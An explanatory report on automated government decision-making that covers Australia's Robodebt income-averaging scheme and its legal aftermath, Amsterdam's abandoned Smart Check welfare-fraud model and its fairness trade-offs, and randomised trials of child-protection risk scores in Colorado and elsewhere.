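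Dana is an invented recipient of a simplified benefit that pays A$550 a fortnight. Recipients can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, then lose 50 cents of it for each dollar above that. Dana earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of Australia's financial year. She then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights on the benefit with no earnings. She reports this honestly and receives A$7,150, the correct amount.

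Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her A$26,000 that year. Spread over 26 fortnights, this comes to A$1,000 each, including the 13 in which she had no work. With that income, her benefit would have been:

$$550 - 0.5 \times (1{,}000 - 100) = 100$$

The software therefore calculates that Centrelink overpaid Dana by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$5,850. Robodebt could also add a 10% penalty, bringing the total to A$6,435. She would have to repay 90% of a benefit she was fully entitled to.

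Every figure in Dana's records is correct. The error comes from estimating fortnightly income from annual income, which works only for people who earn about the same amount each fortnight. If her employer had given the exact dates, the software would have averaged her wages over July to December and found no debt. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, explains in Austaxpolicy that steady earnings are unlikely for many people without standard full-time jobs. Averaging is a particular problem for students, because the academic year does not match the tax year.

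Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Suppose someone receives the same benefit as Dana all year, works in two fortnights, earns A$1,200 in each and does not report it. They owe A$1,100, but their income averaged over the year is A$92 a fortnight, below the A$100 limit, so the software finds no debt.

The system also had ordinary faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted the same wages twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. Better software could have fixed these faults, but it would still have given Dana a debt.

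### What changed when staff stopped checking

The government had matched welfare and tax records for years before Robodebt, and there is a good case for doing so. Even honest people can make mistakes when reporting their income to Centrelink, because their earnings may be irregular or their pay period may not line up with its reporting fortnight. Some are overpaid, and tax records can help the government find them.

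Under the older checks, the department used the match to pick out about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. The department could raise a debt only after this review.

Robodebt's designers wanted to check far more people than before. They started with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken about 43 years to review at the old rate. The government expected the wider budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure, and the savings depended on removing staff from the process. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files its officers used to review in a year.

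Large overpayments were also likely to be less common in the remaining files, because officers had already reviewed the most suspicious cases from those years. The Royal Commission thought those cases had probably yielded most of the money. The department launched the online system nationally without properly evaluating its pilot.

Because no officer investigated, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves. India's voter-roll revision reversed the burden of proof in a similar way. Recipients needed evidence of what they had earned in particular fortnights up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and others were unhelpful. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would go online instead.

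If people did not reply, the software calculated their debts by averaging their annual income. Only about 40% of people had made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department could have expected most recipients not to reply. The department wrote to old postal addresses and to online accounts that former recipients might no longer check. Others confirmed that the annual figure was right, as Dana would have done, but nobody had warned them that the software would then average it. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

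Many of these people first heard about their debt from a debt collector. Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, had A$11,500 taken from her bank account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts.

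The department argued that averages were the best available evidence and that it used them only when recipients had not supplied anything better. It needed some way to deal with people who never replied, since otherwise anyone could keep an overpayment by ignoring the letter. But it could already require employers to produce pay records. This took more staff time, but employers were likely to have the missing information.

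Nobody knows what share of the averaged debts were wrong. The government eventually cancelled or refunded them all, including those of people who had been overpaid.

### Legal advice and ignored warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, gave the first legal warning. They advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, received a briefing that the plan would need new legislation. He agreed that officials should develop the plan and work on the necessary legal changes.

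Eleven days later, a draft proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would stay the same. Cabinet approved the scheme.

By early 2017, newspapers had published many accounts of wrong debts, and the country's main welfare body had explained the flaw in averaging to the responsible minister, Alan Tudge. He had said on television in December 2016, "We will find you, we will track you down". The Royal Commission considers that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme in early 2017. Doing so could have prevented much of the harm. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 reviews under the first online version and about 929,000 under later versions, so roughly four-fifths of the reviews came after the warnings.

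Several outside bodies could have stopped the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined it in 2017. Social Services gave his office a new legal opinion that allowed averaging "as a last resort" but cited no law or court case. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and falsely claimed that the process had since changed to meet its concerns. He reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available, and for years ministers used his report to answer critics.

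Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, cancelled a number of debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned. Human Services corrected those cases but did not appeal or stop averaging. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other recipients were unlikely to learn of them. A recipient could therefore win an appeal without affecting the 20,000 notices sent the next week.

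In August 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but officials never had the draft finalised. When a recipient named Masterton sued in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. That September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averages could not establish a debt without further evidence of a steady income. The government stopped relying solely on averages in November 2019. Shortly afterwards, the Federal Court declared in a case brought by another recipient, Amato, that averages could not prove a debt.

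### Repayments and settlements

In 2020 the government promised to refund debts based wholly or partly on averaging and to cancel any that people had not yet paid.

| Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|
| A$746 million | Refunds to about 381,000 people |
| A$1.751 billion | Debts written off |
| A$112 million | First class action settlement |
| A$475 million | Compensation for about 125,000 people, approved in June 2026 |

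The refunds averaged almost A$2,000 each. The A$1.751 billion probably includes them, because Mortgage Business puts the total unlawful debt at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people. In *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, the minister then handling the matter quotes the Royal Commission's estimate that the scheme cost A$971 million to run and wind back, for a net cost of about A$565 million.

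Lawyers later challenged the first class action settlement because it had not accounted for evidence the Royal Commission uncovered. The new settlement totals A$548.5 million and is the largest from a class action in Australia's history, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Compensation averages about A$3,800 per person. SBS News puts the overall cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

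In September 2026 parliament passed a law to exempt the payments from tax and income tests. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that the firm that financed the case has appealed over its share.

### What happened to the ministers and officials

Holmes found that some of Morrison's evidence about the 2015 briefing was untrue, though she accepted that his department should have told him about possible legal problems. The New Daily (2023) reported that Morrison rejected "completely" every finding against him and said that documents given to the inquiry contradicted them. Holmes also criticised Tudge for using the media to discourage criticism, and another minister, Christian Porter, for not asking his department for its legal advice.

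She referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). *Anti-corruption watchdog won’t pursue robodebt referrals* (The New Daily, 2024) reports that the NACC declined to investigate in June 2024 because it thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence. An independent inspector then examined that decision. The main issue in the *Inspector’s Report into the National Anti-Corruption Commission’s decision not to investigate referrals* (Inspector of the NACC, 2024) was what the NACC's head had done after declaring a conflict of interest over one of the six.

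The NACC did eventually investigate. Its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report*, published in March 2026, found that two senior officials had engaged in corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services staff while they were preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Accurate information at either point could have exposed the unlawful rule, and in 2015 it could have done so before the scheme sent any notices.

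The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison. It blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realise that their advice was misleading, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. It made no recommendations and did not refer anyone for criminal charges.

### New rules on automated decisions

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. It said that people should have a clear way to seek review, agencies should explain in plain language how they automate decisions, and outside experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body to audit automated systems. Publishing the rules could have made a real difference to Robodebt. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, but a welfare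 lawyer who saw the averaging rule could have recognised the problem without technical knowledge.

Other recommendations addressed how the warnings had been lost. They called for proposals to Cabinet to include any legal advice on whether new legislation is needed, and for the tribunal's successor to publish important welfare decisions.

In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, some only in principle, and promised a legal framework for automated decisions. It rejected the commission's closing suggestion to end the special secrecy of Cabinet documents. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* notes that the commission had only asked the government to "consider" legislation on automation, so accepting that recommendation did not commit it to a particular law.

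Three years later, there is still no such law. A public consultation ended in January 2025, and in 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework. In September 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions to the people affected, and would generally prevent them from automating decisions that call for discretion (OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026). The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is working on its own safeguards, according to a press report on Chaney's website (2026).

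Some narrower rules already exist. *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), from OPC, the office that drafts federal laws, explains that a computer system needs express authority in legislation before it can make an administrative decision. This requirement addresses only part of what went wrong, since averaging would have been just as unlawful if a clerk had done it by hand. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by a new privacy duty must also disclose the kinds of personal information their programs use and the types of decisions those programs make. A general description in a privacy policy will not tell someone like Dana how the government calculated her debt.

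The government is extending automation elsewhere in the welfare system. In August 2026 parliament passed a bill to reform the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for disabled people. While the bill was before parliament, Barlow reported in *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary government decisions* that it would, for the first time, allow automation of decisions requiring judgement. In *Robodebt encore?*, Weisenberger (2026) describes a dispute over how much automation the changes involve, amid official denials.

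A separate system penalises unemployed people who do not meet the conditions for their benefits. The government began suspending some of the system's harshest automated penalties more than two years ago because of IT errors and failures to follow social security policy. Brookes (2026) reports in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that these penalties were due to resume in late October 2026. The employment department says it is making the necessary IT changes and improving staff guidance and training. Welfare advocates object that the government has not shown how it has fixed the unlawful decisions.

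## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

In 2019, it emerged that the Dutch government had been using an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years, the authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families into debt and pushed some into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Blind adherence to the tax administration's strict rules was also a cause, according to *Fair decision making in justice with AI*, a page by the Dutch research organisation TNO.

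Amsterdam began designing its own model that same year, called Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), to choose which welfare applications to investigate. The city hoped to avoid another scandal by testing the model for bias, asking outside experts to review it and consulting welfare recipients. It tried the model on real applicants in 2023 and abandoned it that November.

The fullest account comes from a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Amsterdam gave the journalists several versions of the model, but European data-protection law barred it from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests on the real data and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that it had to trust these totals, and that the city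 could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

### What the model looked for

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check every welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Even an investigation that finds nothing can delay money the applicant needs.

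Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first selection of cases to investigate. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find a real problem in a larger share of them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that preventing debt was the main aim, because people must repay any benefit they were not entitled to.

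A flag did not automatically lead to rejection. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a national register of government software, says that one enforcement employee checked whether the flagged application really needed investigating, a second investigated it, and someone from another department made the decision. The city also trained staff to resist automation bias.

The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type of trained risk score. It calculates each feature's effect on the score separately, then adds the effects together, so an official can see how much an applicant's assets, for instance, contributed. Smart Check used 15 features, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal a person's likely ethnic background. The model flagged anyone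 who scored above 0.56.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, some of which staff had labelled "worth investigating". This label covered more than fraud, since an investigation could also end in a rejection, a lower payment or a request to correct the paperwork. The city admitted that the labels depended partly on an employee's interpretation.

Sennay Ghebreab, who directs a university AI laboratory that the city consulted, warned that such data can carry old biases into a new model. If staff had been too quick to label migrants' files as worth investigating, the model would learn to flag similar files. A bias test based on the same kind of judgement would then count those flags as correct.

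### The fairness measure and the first version's bias

The city had to define fairness before it could test for it. Lighthouse Reports calculated four common fairness measures for the first version of the model, and which group the model treated worse depended on the measure.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
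| Share of the whole group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of people without a problem that it wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but Dutch applicants on the last, because flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistakes.

Amsterdam chose the second measure, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and they wanted to spread that burden evenly. They rejected the last measure because they thought it mainly measured the model's efficiency.

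To test the first version, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Leaving nationality out of the model had not prevented these differences, because other features can be correlated with it. By the same measure, the model was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

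The city then applied the same test to its caseworkers, which few governments do before introducing such a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Replacing them with the first version of the model would therefore have shifted needless investigations from some groups to others.

### Why the measures conflict

The fairness measures conflict because problems are more common in one group than in the other. In an invented example, groups A and B each have 100 applicants. Twenty applications in group A have a real problem, compared with 40 in group B. In both groups, a tool catches 80% of the applications with problems and wrongly flags 10% of those without.

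| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with a problem | 20 | 40 |
| Correct flags | 16 | 32 |
| Wrong flags | 8 | 6 |
| Share of the group flagged | 24% | 38% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 8% | 6% |
| Share of people without a problem wrongly flagged | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 67% | 84% |

The tool works equally well in both groups, but looks unfair to A by Amsterdam's measure and by precision, and unfair to B by the share flagged. Evening out one of these figures disturbs another. An official could meet Amsterdam's standard by making the threshold for group A stricter until the tool wrongly flagged only six of its members. An honest applicant would then have a 7.5% risk of being wrongly flagged in group A and a 10% risk in group B. To flag 38 people in each group, the tool would have to flag at least 18 people in group A who had no problem.

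The same conflict follows from the definitions. Let *b* be the base rate in a group, *t* the share of real problems that the tool catches, and *q* its precision. The share *f* of people without a problem whom it wrongly flags is:

$$f = t \times \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{1-q}{q}$$

If *t* and *q* are the same for two groups but *b* differs, *f* must differ too, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly. A better model can narrow several gaps at once, but it cannot close all of them while the base rates differ. Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the problem when it compares it to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing one kind of bias always increases another.

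Even Smart Check's base rates were uncertain. The figures for the first version imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data were worth investigating, compared with about 60% of the others. That difference may have been partly real and partly a result of how staff judged the files.

### Reweighting the training data

The team knew the city would cancel the project unless they corrected the bias. They used reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts when the software fits the model but does not change the records.

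Among cases that staff had labelled worth investigating, the team gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. They did the reverse for the remaining cases. Suppose the training data contain 100 people from each group, and 40 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western cases are worth investigating. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as about 0.83, both add up to 50. The reverse weights also bring the remaining cases to 50 per group. Half of each group in the weighted data is then worth investigating, so a feature that only helps distinguish the two groups no longer helps predict the label.

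After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants in tests, as the team had wanted. The city's own testing also found it 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially on the measure the city had rejected, the share of flags that were wrong.

The first version had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and reweighting widened this gap without the city noticing. Amsterdam later said that its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

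Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials of this kind of problem. He wrote that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee fair treatment of, for example, migrant women, or migrant women in particular postcodes. Each further division leaves fewer people in each group, which makes a bias harder to detect.

### The live pilot

Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model in the spring and summer of 2023. This time a flag could lead to an investigation. Neither the articles about the pilot nor the city's summaries give the number of flags or of confirmed problems, so readers cannot calculate the model's precision from them.

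Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly increased the number of investigations and barely changed the chance that an investigation would find a problem. It suspects that the threshold for investigation was too low. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. A model fitted to such data will tend to give ordinary applications scores that are too high. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold.

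The bias was harder to explain. Reversing the first version's patterns, the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. It also remained more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children.

Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives a more favourable account. It reports that in the final evaluation the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The comparison is uncertain in both accounts. Lighthouse Reports points out that the model had replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

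The number of applicants may help explain why the city found the bias analysis inconclusive. Suppose that half of the 1,600 were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, a difference of about 22%. A gap at least that large would appear by chance about 15% of the time. With twice as many wrong flags in both groups, it would appear by chance only about 3% of the time. The missing counts therefore matter for judging both bias and precision.

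Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about another year to improve it. But the city had made preventing discrimination a condition of the project. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. The council agreed in April 2024 not to extend it or develop the model further.

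### Was the city right to try?

Supporters of the project can point out that it did little harm compared with Robodebt, which Australia kept running despite years of warnings. Amsterdam looked for bias before any flag affected an applicant, let outsiders examine the model and stopped within months of finding a problem. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consulting firm Deloitte.

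Some experts think Amsterdam was wrong to stop Smart Check. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on it, objects that the city returned to a selection process its own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits such systems, asks why governments hold them to a higher standard than their staff. The criticism is fair, since nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias.

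Other Dutch evidence suggests that human enforcement can be unequal. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes an internal analysis at UWV, the national benefits agency, which found that the agency's fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The board had received the analysis the previous December, ten months before the press revealed it.

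The welfare recipients Amsterdam consulted had opposed the project from the beginning. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, first heard about Smart Check in the autumn of 2021. In March 2022 it advised the city to end the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. The council wrote that only about 3% of welfare applications were fraudulent and called the use of an algorithm "disproportionate". The city removed age and several other variables in response, but went ahead with the experiment.

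De Koning doubts that the council would ever have approved, because its members had "too much emotion" about the benefits system. That does not answer their argument about proportionality. If the 3% figure is right, about 48 of the 1,600 applications in the pilot were fraudulent, and the city scored all 1,600 people to look for them. The model could have found more cases than that, because it was also meant to flag honest mistakes that might leave people in debt. Testing for bias cannot show whether finding those cases justifies scoring everyone who asks for help, and the council had asked the city to answer that question first.

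The council's members also believed that the caseworkers' existing process discriminated. Anke van der Vliet, who had campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, said they had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with low benefits, burdensome paperwork and officials' distrust of recipients.

De Zwart likewise recommended ending the project in November 2023. He thought it risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify the risk. He also objects in principle to judging people by predictions of their behaviour, which researchers call predictive optimization. Amnesty International shares that view and, as van Trigt reports in *Amnesty International* (2026), wants a ban on all government risk-profiling algorithms.

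The pilot supports the council's doubts about the benefits, since even the favourable account leaves open whether the model discriminated. It also shows that the city's testing had gaps. Officials had tested the first version on applications without affecting the applicants, and they could have tested the reweighted version on new applications the same way. This would probably have revealed most of the same problems without subjecting anyone to a needless investigation. Elected councillors had little chance to suggest this, because they learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start it.

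### What Amsterdam has done since

Caseworkers again choose which applications to investigate. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to assess applicants again: "Niente, zero, nada". The city had promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by then.

Groot Wassink described a way to measure that bias in a letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*. The city would run another pilot, in which investigators would check randomly chosen people as well as people under suspicion. If the random checks found problems equally often among men and women, but suspicion fell on women twice as often, the city would have evidence of bias in how staff chose cases. Random checks also produce results for people nobody suspected,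 which are missing from the past investigations used to train a model.

The letter also promised lower fines and a clearer distinction between deliberate abuse and mistakes. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit Beleidsregels Handhaving, Participatiewet, IOAW, IOAZ en Bbz 2021* (2024) changed the city's enforcement rules to match. A recipient now breaches the duty to report information only by deliberately withholding it to misuse the benefit. This should make an investigation less dangerous for someone who has made an honest mistake, whether a caseworker or a model selected the case.

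Amsterdam still uses algorithms in its services for poor residents. Since July 2025, it has used one to identify requests for municipal tax relief that qualify, and an employee makes the final decision, according to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*. De Zwart had suggested going further by using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

But even a tool meant to help people can expose them to enforcement. The national benefits service uses an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them a personal adviser. By June 2024, more than 1,800 parents had accepted help, most of whom the algorithm had identified. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that the Netherlands Court of Audit found serious flaws in 2025, and that colleagues who investigate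 abuse could read the advisers' notes. The service still uses the algorithm and has not entered it in the public register.

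## A child-protection risk score tested in a field experiment

Amsterdam stopped its pilot without learning whether the model chose cases better than caseworkers did. A trial in Colorado came much closer to answering that question for a similar kind of score, which helps social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The trial randomly varied whether workers could see a family's score. According to the February 2026 revision of *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries when workers had access to the score. This is the best evidence so far that a risk score can improve a public decision, though the size of the effect is very uncertain.

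### From a phone call to a score

American child-protection agencies receive about four million calls a year and cannot visit every family. A worker often has only minutes to decide whether to investigate, based on the caller's account and the agency's files on the family. If nobody investigates, a child may stay in danger. But investigations can be intrusive and traumatic, and a few end with the child in foster care.

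Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has given its call screeners an automated risk score since August 2016. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how screeners worked before then. State law required an investigation of every report that met its definition of abuse, but screeners could use their judgement on other reports, which were mostly of neglect. They had access to county records on the family but little guidance on how to weigh them, and they never learned what happened to the children afterwards.

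The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gathers records on everyone named in a report. These include earlier reports, court and jail records, contact with other county services and the child's birth record, but not race. For each child, it estimates the probability that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. Models of this type usually have the form:

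$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_kx_k)}}$$

Each *x* is a fact from the records, such as the number of earlier reports, and each *w* is the weight the developers estimated for that fact from past cases. Allegheny's later versions and the Colorado tool use a method called LASSO, which sets the weights of the least informative facts to zero. The software converts the probability into a score from 1 to 20, and the Allegheny screener sees the highest score in the household.

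Allegheny attaches default decisions to some scores. If a score is above 17 and a child is 16 or younger, the default is to investigate, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to do otherwise. If the scores are low and all the children are older, the software recommends no investigation, but the screener is free to ignore this. In all other cases the screener sees the score without a recommendation.

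### Removal as a proxy for harm

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm". A research summary from the department (2024) describes the target more precisely, as safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal.

Removal is therefore a proxy for harm. The developers of the Colorado tool chose it because it is one of the more reliable signs of serious concern in an agency's files. But undiscovered abuse does not lead to removal, and removal depends on the judgement of caseworkers and courts. As with Amsterdam's training data, a model trained on such decisions can pick up old biases.

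The developers did not have hospital records when they built the Colorado model, so these records provide a separate check on the proxy. Grimon and Mills found that children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. The score therefore contains information about harm, even if it also reflects the agency's past decisions.

### The experiment

The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 in one of Colorado's largest counties. Its tool was related to Allegheny's, and the same research centre developed it using about 500,000 past records of reported children. The tool used several hundred facts, mainly about earlier contact with child protection, and left out race, ethnicity and disability. About 48% of children with a score of 20 would be removed from home within two years, compared with 14% of those with a score of 15 and fewer than 0.5%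 of those with a score of 1. Given one child who was later removed and one who was not, the model would rank the first as riskier about 76% of the time.

The model did not use the new allegation because the state's servers did not hold the text of incoming reports. The workers knew this and had trained on examples. The law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and a low score. A child with a long history may score highly even when the latest call describes nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect.

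Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to review new reports. After hearing the allegation read out, the team could look up the score before deciding if the family was in the treatment group, but the screen showed no score for families in the control group. Households that were reported again stayed in their original group. The analysis covers 4,681 children, and teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. Grimon and Mills compared everyone in the treatment group with everyone in the control group, including families whose teams never looked at the score, so the results measure the effect of making the score available.

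The researchers linked the children to hospital records from across the state. They counted only the records starting 30 days after the first report, because an investigation can itself lead to a medical visit. The *p*-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if access to the score had no effect.

| Type of hospital visit | Average per 100 control children | Change with access to the score | *p*-value |
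|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 54.3 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Related to drugs or alcohol | 7.9 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 1.2 | −16% | 0.59 |

All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the changes has a *p*-value below 0.05, the usual standard. For injuries, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. Grimon and Mills reported the fall as 29% in an earlier version of the paper.

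The evidence for a real effect comes more from the six measures together. Grimon and Mills combined them into a harm index that weights each equally, and the index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). They had registered the six measures before the trial, but not the method of combining them. Other methods also showed a fall. The weakest result came from a simple count of separate visits, which fell by 13% (*p* = 0.10).

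The clearest change was among the children with the most hospital visits. About 1.5% of the control group were in the top 1% of the whole sample for visits, and access to the score reduced that share by 60%, or about 20 children (*p* = 0.004). The researchers had not registered this test in advance either, so another trial would need to confirm the result. They found no significant change in foster-care removals or new reports, but the trial was too small to detect even a large change in removals.

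### Racial gaps

Black children in the control group were much more likely to be investigated than other children. Among children with below-average risk scores, the gap was 60 percentage points. When workers could see the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score prompted workers to compare these children with others at similar risk instead of relying on a stereotype.

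This finding is fragile because the trial included only about 170 Black children. Some groups in the comparison had as few as 23, so one child could change a group's rate by more than four percentage points. Siblings also shared one decision, so there were fewer decisions than children. The tool also seemed to narrow the differences in hospital-recorded harm between Black and white children, Hispanic and non-Hispanic children, poorer and richer children, and girls and boys. These reductions were large but not statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four gaps together, which the researchers later traced to an error in how their software ran the test.

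### What workers did with the score

Workers investigated about 30% of the children whether or not they could see the score, and seeing it did not make them more likely to investigate children with high scores. If the tool reduced harm, it must have done so by changing which children they chose for reasons other than a high score.

Some evidence supports this. Investigators found injuries on about 6% of the children they visited in the control group, and on five percentage points more in the treatment group. Children whom workers decided not to investigate also had less harm later if the workers had seen the score. Better selection alone could explain the second result, because fewer children in danger would be left uninvestigated. But better selection could lower the average harm across all children only if the investigations helped some of them.

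Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and let them focus more on the new allegation. When teams had access to the score, their notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and also about 4 points more likely to use words such as "new" and "prior". Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. But the notes changed only slightly overall, and a model used to predict from their topics whether a team had access to the score did little better than chance. Grimon and Mills also cannot rule out that any reminder of a family's history would have helped, whatever the score was.

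A risk score can have little effect on a discussion. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of meetings about 207 reports in Douglas County, also in Colorado. In some of the meetings, workers had access to a similar tool. They welcomed scores that confirmed what they already thought and called mid-range scores "useless". When a score contradicted their view, they usually explained it away, often by pointing out that the tool relied on old records and had no information about the new report. A high score changed the decision in only two cases.

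These workers showed little automation bias, but they often used the score too late for it to direct their attention. Their instructions were to discuss the report and form an initial view before looking up the score. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, teams looked it up before they deliberated. This difference might explain why the tool seemed to help there, though nobody has tested the two orders against each other.

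A second randomised trial found a more direct effect. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 reported children in Northampton County, where supervisors used a score to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and to fewer later reports of maltreatment. They found no sign that using the score widened racial gaps. This is evidence that scores can help, but later reports are a weaker measure than hospital records because they depend on who is watching the family.

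### Would the score do better alone?

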